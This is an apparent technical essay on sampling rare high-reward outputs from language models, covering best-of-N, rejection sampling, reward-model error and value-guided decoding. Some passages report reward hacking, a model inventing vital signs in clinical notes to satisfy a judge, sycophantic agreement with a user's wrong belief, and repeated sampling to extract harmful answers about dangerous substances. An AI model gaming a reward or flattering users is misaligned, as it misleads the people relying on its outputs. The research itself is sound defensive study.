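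Suppose the share of tasks with p below x is √x, which corresponds to b = 0.5. Then 1% of tasks have p below one in ten thousand, and 0.1% have p below one in a million. The average success rate is one third, and the table compares this set with one in which every task has p = 1/3.

| Attempts | Unsolved, equally hard tasks | Unsolved, spread-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27% |
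| 100 | effectively none | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | effectively none | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | effectively none | 0.9% |

With b = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct left 17.1 percent of the MATH problems unsolved after 100 attempts and 1.6 percent after 10,000, which also implies an exponent of about 0.5. This estimate is rough because only two problems were left at the end.

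A task with success probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. When b is 1 or less, the average of 1/p over all tasks is infinite, even though 1/p is finite for each task. The average success rate on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many attempts it takes to solve every task in it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average requires a density of this form near zero. (They work with the negative log of coverage, which is nearly equal to the unsolved share when coverage is high.) This explains an exception in a second dataset, from Hughes and colleagues, who repeatedly tried to get several chatbots to comply with 159 harmful requests. The curve followed a power law for most of the chatbots but fell faster for Llama 3 8B, because every request succeeded within the sampling budget and no tail of very hard ones remained.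 Any finite benchmark should end the same way if no p is exactly zero, because the curve becomes exponential once only the hardest task is left.

They can only conjecture why benchmarks have such a tail. Designers may deliberately include a range of difficulties, and researchers may be more likely to write about a curve that follows a neat law.

The theory also gives a way to predict the curve with less compute. The usual method fits a line to measured coverage on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution of p whose probability below the measurable range matches the share of tasks with no success. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold. The method estimates how many tasks are very hard, but it can't determine whether a particular unsolved task has a p of one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion.

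### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

If only one known string counts as a success, p can be computed without sampling, as the product of the string's token probabilities. If many strings count, the probability of one known success is a lower bound on p, but it may be far below p. When no successful string is known, p is difficult to estimate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of that case. They took small transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often a random input makes the model rank a given token first. The output is deterministic here, so the probability is over inputs and not, as elsewhere in this discussion, over outputs for one prompt. For each of eight input distributions they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true frequencies, and picked 256 tokens with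 frequencies between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model. The rarest targets were therefore about 15,000 times too rare to expect even one hit by plain sampling. (Their "true" values are shaky at that end too, since a frequency of one in a billion yields only about four hits in 4.3 billion runs.)

The more accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the event is common and then corrects for the change. If an event with probability one in a million occurs in a tenth of the altered draws, each hit gets an average weight of one in a hundred thousand, which brings the estimate back to one in a million. To find such a distribution, Wu and Hilton tilted the original input distribution towards inputs that give the target token a high score. This is the same exponential tilt as pi_beta,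 with the token's score as the reward. The score varies even among inputs where the token doesn't rank first, so it can guide the search before the first hit.

Their other approach records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs, without searching for a hit. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent. The approach did worse than importance sampling but better than guessing a constant.

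Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and the error measure Wu and Hilton used is infinite at zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real user wouldn't have those probabilities, and propose an error measure that stays finite.

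They also propose an estimator based on splitting, which breaks a rare event into stages. If a tenth of the samples pass each of six stages, the event has a probability of one in a million. After each stage, the method copies the surviving samples and moves them by a random walk that stays above the current threshold. Raising beta in stages saved no computation because it needed fresh draws from the prior, which splitting avoids. The walk moves through the language model's internal activations and relies on a fitted model of how they vary, so errors in that fitted model bias the result. When the error measure treated over- and underestimates about equally, splitting was more accurate than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly as accurate on the two-layer one. When the measure penalized underestimates much more, recombination could do better because it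 tends to overestimate.

These results concern one token from a small model, and I don't think anyone could use them to estimate the chance that a frontier model writes a particular kind of proof. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about usually involve long outputs.

### Forecasting from the best prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used full-sized chatbots but studied a different quantity. They wanted to know how high p gets on the worst of many prompts when a developer can test only a small sample of them.

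Let Q(n) be the value of p that one prompt in n exceeds. Their method assumes that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, a form suggested by the statistics of extreme values, and fits this curve to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Suppose one prompt in 100 has p above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has p above 10^−4. This tenfold increase in n multiplies −log₁₀ Q(n) by two thirds, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.7 and then 1.8, so the method forecasts that one prompt in 10,000 has p above 0.2 percent and one in 100,000 has p above 1.7 percent.

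In the main test, a model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, asking how to make it. Jones and colleagues computed the probability that versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 would respond to each query with one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some errors must have been much larger. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It produced underestimates 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method based on extreme values.

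A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used at least 100 sampled outputs per query and counted every answer that contained a key term, which is a broader target than one specific answer. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, perhaps partly because very small probabilities can't be measured with so few samples.

The forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and they assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Someone who adapts their prompts to the model's replies would break that assumption.

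### The Erdős problems

Open mathematics provides a current example of sparse success. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of them open in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt, a $300 budget and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

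Each of these attempts was an agent run in which the model could write code, search an offline library of papers, test partial proofs in Lean, and revise them for hours. This is very different from independently sampling one output and accepting or rejecting it, so the success rate of such runs is weak evidence of the prior probability of writing the final proof in a single attempt. One can still define p for a whole run with a given budget.

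Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
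| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Another 56 conjectures had between two and five attempts each, and all 172 attempts failed. If we treat the attempts as independent, their average success rate is below about 1.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. Any one conjecture could still have a much higher p, since three failures in a row are common even when p is 30 percent.

The value of p varies between problems here too. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by a success rate of 3 percent. That estimate is reasonable if each attempt is on a new conjecture drawn at random from the list, until one is solved. It is far too high for problem 126, and possibly far too low for most of the others.

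The success rates also depend on the requirement for a formal proof, because a model might find the right argument but run out of money while formalising it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier Erdős problem, on unit distances, whose AI-generated solution took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the page that tracks the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. The count includes solutions by humans or AI, and many of them came from one OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. We can't calculate a success rate from this count without knowing the number of failed attempts.

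### How far a different model or prompt moves p

How rare a high-reward output is depends on both the prompt and the model. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts on problems 74 and 126, and each solution cost less than $300. The other four models had one attempt at each problem and failed all eight, which puts their average success rate below about 31 percent. Selecting problems because Astra's first attempt succeeded could overstate its success rate, but its other eight attempts at these two also succeeded.

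Brown and colleagues' curves show a similar effect over a much wider range. Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered more of MATH in 100 attempts per problem than Pythia-160M did in 10,000. Within a model family, they found that coverage curves plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts have about the same shape, and that a stronger model mostly shifts the curve sideways. Multiplying every small p by the same factor would produce such a shift, because ten attempts at p have about the same chance of producing a success as one attempt at 10p. The curves don't show which problems became easier, so they can't confirm this explanation.

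A larger model isn't always more likely to produce a given target. The film quote mentioned earlier was probably at least 16 times rarer for Qwen3-8B than for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. A model with a higher p also may not be worth its price. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6 percent of SWE-bench Lite for about $11, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39.

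For a fixed model, the wording of a request can also matter a great deal. In some of Jones and colleagues' tests, no prompt in the initial sample had a p above one half, but a larger set from the same source contained prompts that did. Those prompts, however, got the model to do something it was already able to do but had been refusing. It is less clear whether wording helps as much with a problem at the limit of a model's ability. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on OEIS Open, another benchmark of unsolved conjectures, neither a more elaborate agent nor a library of papers improved accuracy over a basic agent with minimal tools.

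## What happens when the reward model is wrong about rare outputs?

Rejection sampling concentrates on the outputs that the reward model scores highest, including any that it overrates. Suppose that one prior output in a million is a true success, and that one in ten thousand is a failure to which the reward model wrongly gives the top reward. The reward model is then right about 99.99 percent of the prior's outputs. If beta is large enough to reject everything else, the share of accepted outputs that are true successes is

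0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) = 0.0099

or about 1 percent. An accepted output takes about 9,900 proposals on average, which looks like a hundredfold saving over the million proposals calculated earlier. But a true success still takes a million proposals, and it arrives mixed in with about 100 false ones.

Drawing more samples doesn't change the share of true successes. Neither does a larger beta, because true and false successes have the same reward and therefore keep their prior odds of 1 to 100. If the reward model scores false successes slightly higher, a larger beta lowers the share. With a reward of 1.1 for false successes and 1 for true ones, the share is only 0.14 percent at beta 20.

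### Why best-of-N eventually gets worse

Reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect reward lowers the true one, can occur even when good outputs are common. Suppose that 10 percent of the prior's outputs are good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The reward model correctly gives 1 to the good outputs and 0 to nearly all the others, but it gives 2 to one output in ten thousand whose true reward is 0. Best-of-N returns one of these overrated outputs whenever its N samples include one, which becomes more likely as N grows.

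| Draws, N | Good | Overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 0.1% |
| 66 | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

The best N is 66. Beyond that, extra draws barely improve the chance of finding a good output, but they keep raising the chance of finding an overrated one, which is always selected over the good ones.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-N and similar methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation increases or turns exactly once. The turn can be a peak, as in the table, or a trough, which they call "reward grokking". They claim this for any bounded, nonnegative true reward, which is too broad. A counterexample is a true reward of 1 for outputs that the reward model ranks between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01 percent, and 0 for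 all others. Best-of-N's average true reward then rises from 0.09 at N = 1 to 0.71 at N = 25, falls to 0.06 at N = 500, and rises again to 0.99 at N = 50,000. For best-of-N, the claim holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the reward model's ranking rises.

### How much an imperfect reward model can guarantee

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* studies how good an output any method can return from N draws when it sees the reward model's scores but not the true rewards. Both the scores and the true rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The paper measures the reward model's quality by its mean squared error ε² over the prior's outputs. It measures a method's success by regret, which is how far the method's average true reward falls below that of some better distribution, the comparator.

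The effect of reward model errors depends on coverage, C, which is the density ratio of the comparator to the prior, averaged over outputs drawn from the comparator. C equals the chi-squared divergence defined earlier plus one. If a comparator returns only successes, in their prior proportions, its density ratio is 1/p on every success, so C = 1/p.

Coverage matters because it limits how much a change of distribution can magnify the reward model's errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

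average error under the comparator = average under the prior of (density ratio × error)

≤ √(average of density ratio² × average of error²) = √(C ε²)

The last step holds because the average of the squared ratio under the prior equals the average ratio under the comparator. The paper proves that this limit is close to the best possible. For any method and any permitted C of at least 16, there is a true reward, reward model and comparator for which the regret is at least a quarter of √(C ε²). More computation can't lower this bound, because the reward model's scores don't contain the missing information about the true reward.

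In the example with one true success in a million, C is a million and ε² is 0.0001, so √(C ε²) is 10. Regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is uninformative. To bring √(C ε²) down to 0.1, the reward model could wrongly pass at most one output in a hundred million.

### The two terms for best-of-N

For best-of-N, the paper proves that, once N is somewhat larger than C and ignoring constant factors,

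regret ≤ R_max × C × log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N ε²)

The term with N in its denominator accounts for the risk that none of the draws is as good as the comparator's outputs, and the square-root term accounts for outputs that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by at most N, so its coverage is at most N, and the Cauchy–Schwarz step gives √(N ε²).

Setting the two terms equal and leaving out the logarithm gives N = (R_max × C/ε)^(2/3). In the example with 10 percent good outputs, C is 10, ε is 0.02 and R_max is 2, so the formula gives 100 draws, while the exact optimum is 66.

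Even at the best N, the bound on best-of-N's regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the general limit √(C ε²) shrinks in proportion to ε. Making ε a thousand times smaller therefore improves best-of-N's bound only a hundredfold. Examples in the paper show that the worst-case regret does shrink this slowly, and that for some rewards the regret does grow like √(N ε²).

Best-of-N does better when the comparator's largest density ratio is close to its average ratio. With a suitable N, the regret of Best-of-N is then within a logarithmic factor of the general limit. The two ratios are equal for a comparator that returns only successes, in their prior proportions, because every success has the same ratio.

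### A target that grows linearly with reward

The paper's alternative replaces the KL divergence in the usual objective with half the chi-squared divergence. The resulting target is

target(y) = p0(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/b)

Here r is the estimated reward, b is the regularisation coefficient, which corresponds to 1/beta, and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. An output with a reward below λ gets zero probability. Above λ, the density ratio grows linearly with the reward, so a large overestimate of the reward distorts the distribution less than it would in an exponent.

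The next table applies both targets to the example with 10 percent good outputs. Draws are the average number needed for one exact sample or, for best-of-N, the fixed N. A beta of 4.55 gives the exponential tilt its highest share of good outputs.

| Method | Ordinary | Good | Overrated | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, beta 4.55 | 8.0% | 84.0% | 8.0% | 800 |
| Exponential tilt, beta 10 | 0.002% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 9,600 |
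| Linear target, b = 0.1 | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Linear target, b = 0.001 | 0% | 89.9% | 10.1% | 1,009 |
| Best of 66 | 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.7% | 66 |

The exponential tilt can't suppress the ordinary outputs without also favouring the overrated ones. The linear target can, as long as b isn't too small, but at b = 0.0001 it returns only overrated outputs.

Rejection sampling from the linear target needs few proposals because its density ratio has a low maximum. The constant λ is never below −b when rewards are nonnegative, so the ratio is at most R_max/b + 1. With R_max = 1 and b = 0.1, this means at most 11 proposals per accepted output. The corresponding worst case for the exponential tilt is exp(R_max/b), or about 22,000 proposals.

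The paper's remark on the exponential tilt gives exp(R_max/b) as a lower bound on the density ratio. For rewards between 0 and R_max, it is an upper bound, because the true ratio also divides by Z, which is at least 1.

The same b also gives different strengths of selection under the linear target and the exponential tilt. In the three-output example at b = 0.1, the linear target needs 10.5 proposals and returns the excellent output 1 percent of the time, while the exponential tilt needs 585 and returns it 59 percent of the time. Lowering b to 0.001 raises the linear target's rate to 50.5 percent, but it then needs 505 proposals. The Np limit also applies to the linear target, so a needle reward still takes about 1/p proposals per success.

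### Sampling from the linear target

In practice λ is unknown, so the paper's algorithm, inference-time pessimism, estimates it from N draws. It then runs rejection sampling on up to N more draws and accepts each with a probability proportional to its estimated density ratio. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw from the prior. With enough draws, about R_max/b times a logarithm, its regret is at most a constant times

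√(C ε²) + b C + ε²/b

A larger b keeps the target closer to the prior, which increases the middle term, while a smaller b gives the reward model's errors more influence. Setting b = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √(C ε²), so the regret matches the general limit up to a constant.

With b fixed, this bound holds for every sufficiently large N, because more draws move the sampler closer to the same target rather than toward the highest score. Performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guarantee. The user also has to choose b, and the ideal value depends on C and ε, which are rarely known.

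### What the experiments found

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* tests the algorithm on school-level maths (GSM8K), college maths and chemistry questions (MMLU), and harder maths (MATH). The experimenters generated about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly resampled from them. They used four open reward models, from the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST to ARMO-RM, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared best-of-N at N = 8,192 with inference-time pessimism limited to the same number of answers.

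The table gives results for Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Each cell shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer, with pessimism before the slash and best-of-N after it.

| Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
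| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

With the OASST reward model, choosing among 8,192 answers made Phi-3-Mini less accurate on GSM8K and MMLU than taking one answer at random. Pessimism nearly eliminated the loss on MMLU and produced a small gain on GSM8K. With Llama-RM, the methods performed almost equally. The reported uncertainties are about 1 point on GSM8K but 4 to 6 points on the other tasks, so chance could explain most of the differences on those tasks.

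Across the four language models in the published tables, pessimism has the higher average in 28 of 44 comparisons, best-of-N has it in 15, and they tie in one. The clearest win for best-of-N is on GSM8K with Mistral-7B and ARMO-RM, where it improved accuracy by 63.7 percent, compared with 53.2 percent for pessimism. The setup favours pessimism, because the experimenters chose the best b for pessimism in each case but held N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They report that the two methods perform similarly when N is tuned too.

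Their explanation is that answers in these tasks are simply right or wrong, so the ideal distribution has the same density ratio on every right answer, and best-of-N is already near-optimal in that case. They also plotted ARMO-RM's scores for one GSM8K question and found that the highest-scoring answer was right. With enough draws, best-of-N would always answer that question correctly, and caution about high scores could only hurt. They expect pessimism to help more on tasks such as judging whole proofs, but they didn't test this.

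### Which outputs should an expert check?

Pessimism limits the damage from overrated outputs but doesn't identify them. To correct the reward model, someone has to label some of those outputs, and a random sample from the prior rarely contains any. In the example with one false success in ten thousand, an expert would have to label 10,000 prior outputs on average to find one. But 99 percent of the outputs the sampler accepts are false successes, so labeling just one of these would almost certainly expose the problem. Correcting the reward model still wouldn't make true successes easier to find.

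Dandapanthula and colleagues turn this idea into a method, envelope sampling. They start from an automated judge, assume that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, and consider every reward within that range. For each output, they find the highest probability that a model tilted by any of these rewards could give it. These highest probabilities form the envelope, and dividing them by their sum, E, gives the distribution from which to draw outputs for labelling. Their theorem shows that, after the judge is corrected, the regret is at most the judge's remaining error on the labelled distribution times a coverage factor. Sampling from the envelope makes the worst-case coverage factor as small as possible.

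To draw from the envelope, they take proposals from the model already tilted towards the judge. The range of plausible rewards has a limit S on how much the judge's error can vary between outputs. Let s be the tilted model's probability of an output. For rare outputs, where this limit is the binding one, the acceptance probability is

1 / (1 − s + s × exp(beta × S))

Outputs with s far below exp(−beta × S) nearly always pass, and much more likely outputs rarely do. This shifts the labels towards outputs that the tilted model produces less often. The overall acceptance rate is E × exp(−beta × S).

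### The clinical notes experiment

Dandapanthula and colleagues used this rejection sampler in an experiment on clinical notes. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and Qwen3-8B judged how complete they were. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the "true" rewards in place of a physician. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs. In one conversation the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the judge gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other invented readings.

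For each way of choosing notes, another model saw eight labelled notes and then rewrote the judge's scoring rules. The experimenters then trained Qwen3-4B against the corrected judge with DPO. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality, from 0 to 1 | Notes with at least three invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
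| No training | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Original model | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Envelope | 0.658 | 1.0% |

Labels from the envelope prevented most of the harm, but quality was barely above the untrained model's. The 95 percent interval for the difference in fabrication is wide, from 5 to 41 percentage points, because there were only three runs and 16 test conversations. No physician checked the notes.

Rejection took little computation here because the experimenters set S so that 80 percent of proposals passed. The distribution of accepted notes therefore differed from that of the proposals by at most 0.2 in total variation distance. Most of the benefit probably came from taking notes from the judge-trained model, and the paper's results confirm that labelling its outputs directly also works in this task. The envelope has a clearer advantage when the judge overrates several rare outputs by different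 amounts or underrates typical ones.

### Where envelope rejection needs too many proposals

The acceptance rate contains the factor exp(−beta × S), so it can become very small when the judge might be badly wrong and beta is large. One simulation had five possible outputs, with beta set to 2 and S to 7. E can't exceed 5 with five outputs, and 5 × exp(−14) gives about 240,000 proposals per accepted output. Raising S to 9 increased this number to 13 million. Across 486 simulated settings, each limited to 200,000 proposals, only 252 produced the 512 samples requested and 167 produced none. The highest expected number of proposals was 2.5 × 10^45.

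The problem also appeared with a real language model, Qwen3.8-27B. It answered trivia questions after a user had expressed a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Tilting the model towards the judge at beta 4 raised its error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 percent. The error rate was still above 33 percent after 256 labels drawn from the original model, but fell to 2.1 percent with 256 labels from the envelope. Each question had two permitted answers, so the experimenters could compute the envelope exactly. Across the settings they tried for this task, rejection sampling would have needed between 10.5 and 13 billion proposals per accepted answer.

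### Tuning or reversing the tilt with trusted labels

We can also use a small set of trusted labels to decide how strongly to trust the reward model, without correcting the model itself. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, uses outputs with both estimated and true rewards to find the point where the true reward peaks. It then sets N for best-of-N, the average number of draws for best-of-Poisson, or beta for soft best-of-N with a fixed N.

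Wang and colleagues adjust two strengths at once. Their target is proportional to

p0(y)^alpha × exp(beta × r(y))

An alpha above 1 favours outputs that already have high probability under the language model, while an alpha below 1 reduces the prior's influence. A negative beta reverses the tilt, which is useful if the labels show that the reward model tends to give worse answers higher scores.

Their algorithm generates several candidates for each of a few prompts, obtains each candidate's true reward, and adjusts alpha and beta by gradient ascent to maximise the average true reward of soft best-of-N's choices. For maths problems, the true rewards can come from known answers. Exact rejection sampling would suit this target poorly, because the acceptance test would have to include p0(y)^(alpha − 1). If two long outputs differ by 50 nats in log probability, an alpha of 1.2 alone changes their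 relative weights by a factor of about 22,000.

The calibration candidates come from the prior, so they can miss rare errors for the same reason random labels do. Suppose there are 100 prompts with 16 candidates each, and one candidate in ten thousand is a false success. The calibration set then contains no false successes 85 percent of the time. A beta fitted to such a set may work for choosing among 16 candidates but be far too large for choosing among 10,000, which include at least one false success 63 percent of the time.

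Wang and colleagues also extend the target to several reward models, each with its own weight. Their analysis of questions with two possible answers shows how much this can help. Suppose each model's log odds in favour of the right answer have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across questions. One model is then right 84 percent of the time, and ten models with independent errors are right 99.9 percent of the time when combined. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the figure for ten models is only 91 percent, and adding more models cannot raise it above about 92 percent. If every reward model overrates the same rare outputs, averaging their scores leaves those outputs at the top.

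## Can guidance on partial outputs raise the acceptance rate?

A sampler that can estimate how promising a partial output is can accept or reject one token at a time, which sometimes takes exponentially fewer draws than testing complete outputs. But reliable estimates are hard to get. For a needle reward, making one from random completions takes about as many attempts as finding a success.

### Sampling with the exact value function

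The value function V, the average of exp(beta r) over the prior's completions of a prefix, gives the right judgement. It equals Z before the first token and exp(beta r) for a complete output. The earlier formula for the tilted model's next token gave its probability only up to a constant, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that the constant is 1/V(prefix):

pi_beta(next token | prefix) = p0(next token | prefix) × V(extended prefix) / V(prefix)

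The ratio of the two values is the density ratio for a single token. When we multiply these ratios along an output, the intermediate values cancel and leave exp(beta r)/Z, the density ratio of the whole output. Rejection sampling on complete outputs needs as many draws as the largest such product. Rejection sampling on single tokens handles each factor separately, so the numbers of draws add instead of multiplying.

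In the three-output example at beta 10, V is 37.6 at the start, 367 after "If" and 22,026 for the excellent output. The ratios between successive values are 9.8 and 60, and their product is the same 585 as before. Accepting the output in two steps, first the first token and then the rest, takes about 68 draws on average.

The saving grows with length. The table uses two earlier examples, each with 100 tokens. In the first, every token is 0 or 1 and each 1 adds one unit of reward, with beta set to 1. In the second, the text must avoid one of three equally likely letters.

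| Example | Largest ratio per token | Complete outputs drawn | Single tokens drawn, with exact V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for each 1 | 1.46 | 3 × 10^16 | 146 |
| Forbidden letter | 1.5 | 4 × 10^17 | 150 |

Both value functions have simple formulas. In the forbidden-letter example, V is 2/3 raised to the number of remaining tokens, or zero if the letter has already appeared. Nobody has such a formula when the reward is whether a proof is correct.

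### Estimating values for a needle reward

For a needle reward, the value of a prefix depends only on its success chance, the probability that the prior completes it into a success:

V(prefix) = 1 + (exp(beta) − 1) × success chance

The success chance is p before the first token. If p is one in a million and no token more than doubles the chance, the chance after ten tokens is at most about 0.1 percent. Early prefixes are therefore the hardest to evaluate by sampling.

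Suppose that half of the prior's first tokens lead to a success chance of two in a million and the other half lead to zero. If we complete a good first token at random, we need 500,000 attempts on average to get one success. By then we already have a successful output, so the estimate of that token's success chance is useful only for drawing further samples.

Developers usually spread this computation over many samples by training a network. They generate outputs from the prior and fit the network to predict the final weight from each prefix. But if p is one in a million, there is a 99 percent chance that 10,000 training outputs contain no success. The network then learns that every prefix is equally unlikely to succeed. A network trained on easier problems might still recognise a promising start to a hard one, but only if it generalises well, which the theory below assumes.

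### Restarting from a chosen prefix

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that without a value function to score partial outputs, any algorithm has a running time similar to that of rejection sampling on complete outputs. This holds even if the algorithm can return to any partial output and continue from there.

Restarting doesn't help by itself. In the earlier example, the prior is uniform over a million outputs and only one succeeds. If the outputs are sequences of 20 fair coin flips, every next-token probability is one half, whatever the prefix, so restarting reveals nothing. Finding the success still takes about 500,000 reward checks.

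Restarting helps when the prior itself favors the successful output. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) studies a model with one hidden path of tokens. On the path, the correct next token is slightly more likely than the others. After a wrong token, all continuations are equally likely and give no information about the path.

Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens, the path is 50 tokens long, and the correct token has a probability of 0.5 at each step. An algorithm that always starts from the beginning reaches the 50th position only if it samples the first 49 tokens correctly, which happens on average once in 2^49 outputs. By Rege's bound, it needs at least 1.9 × 10^14 outputs to have a two-thirds chance of telling apart two paths that differ only in their last token. The same bound holds even if the algorithm is given the full next-token probabilities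 along each sampled output.

An algorithm that can return to a prefix and extend it by one token avoids the problem. It draws 93 next tokens at the first position, keeps the most common one, and does the same at each later position. It recovers the whole path with at least 95 percent probability, using 4,650 single-token draws in total.

Rege then adds a needle reward for one string that follows the path and ends in one of two tokens. The reward is large enough that the tilted model returns this string about 80 percent of the time. An algorithm that can choose prefixes to sample from can write down the exact tilted model with one reward check and a number of draws that grows roughly in proportion to length. If it can only draw fresh outputs and has a fixed number of reward checks, the number of draws it needs grows exponentially with length.

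The right kind of access can make a needle easy to find, but only because the correct token is the most likely one under this prior at every step. Choosing the most likely token each time would also find it. A proof that a model almost never writes probably includes steps that have low probability under the model, so the prior can't guide the search in the same way.

The result also matters for people who use a model through a company's interface. Seeing the probabilities of the generated tokens tells them more about each output, but doesn't let them choose where generation resumes.

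### How small errors add up

In practice, a sampler has to use an estimated value function, W. Rohatgi and colleagues show with the forbidden-letter example that small errors in W can ruin token-by-token sampling. Suppose the permitted letters are a and b, and W is 10 percent too high for every prefix ending in a and exact for all other prefixes. The sampler then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 percent, instead of 50 percent.

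| Tokens | Expected number of a's | Correct number | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.4 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 5,000 | 0.98 |

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length H, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of H. The total variation distance is therefore on the order of the error times the square root of H, until it approaches 1.

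All of these outputs still avoid the forbidden letter, which is enough for a user who wants any valid text. At 10,000 tokens, however, their distribution is almost entirely wrong for a user who needs exact samples from the tilted model.

A late estimate does more damage. In the example that rewards each 1, suppose that W returns the value of the prefix without its newest token. This estimate is always within a factor of two of the true value, but it is the same whether the newest token is a 1 or a 0, so the share of 1s stays at 50 percent instead of rising to 73 percent.

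Errors don't accumulate in this way if W is the exact value function of some other reward. The sampler then draws exactly from that reward's tilted model, so its error is no larger than the difference between that model and the intended one. Training a network separately on each prefix does not guarantee that it meets this condition.

### Sampling with backtracking

A late estimate still shows, one token later, that the last choice was bad. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in VGB, a sampler that can delete tokens as well as add them. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree and walks through it at random. From its current prefix, it chooses between these moves:

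- Add a token, with weight p0(token | prefix) × W(extended prefix).
- Delete the last token, with weight W(current prefix).

Half of the time it stays where it is, a technical device that makes the walk settle down.

Multiplying all the weights at a prefix by that prefix's prior probability leaves the odds between its moves unchanged. After this rescaling, adding a token has weight p0(extended prefix) × W(extended prefix), and deleting that token has the same weight. Because the weights are symmetric, the walk visits each prefix in the long run in proportion to the total rescaled weight of its moves.

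From a complete output y, the walk can only move by deletion, and that move has weight p0(y) × W(y). If the sampler sets W(y) to the true exp(beta r) for complete outputs, this weight is proportional to the tilted probability. Errors in W at unfinished prefixes can slow the walk, but they don't change the relative frequencies of complete outputs.

With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to V(prefix), which is also the weight for deleting one. The walk therefore goes forwards and backwards equally often, so it takes about H² steps to get H tokens from its start. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if W is always within a factor of 1 + e of V, on the order of H² × (1 + e)^4 steps are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

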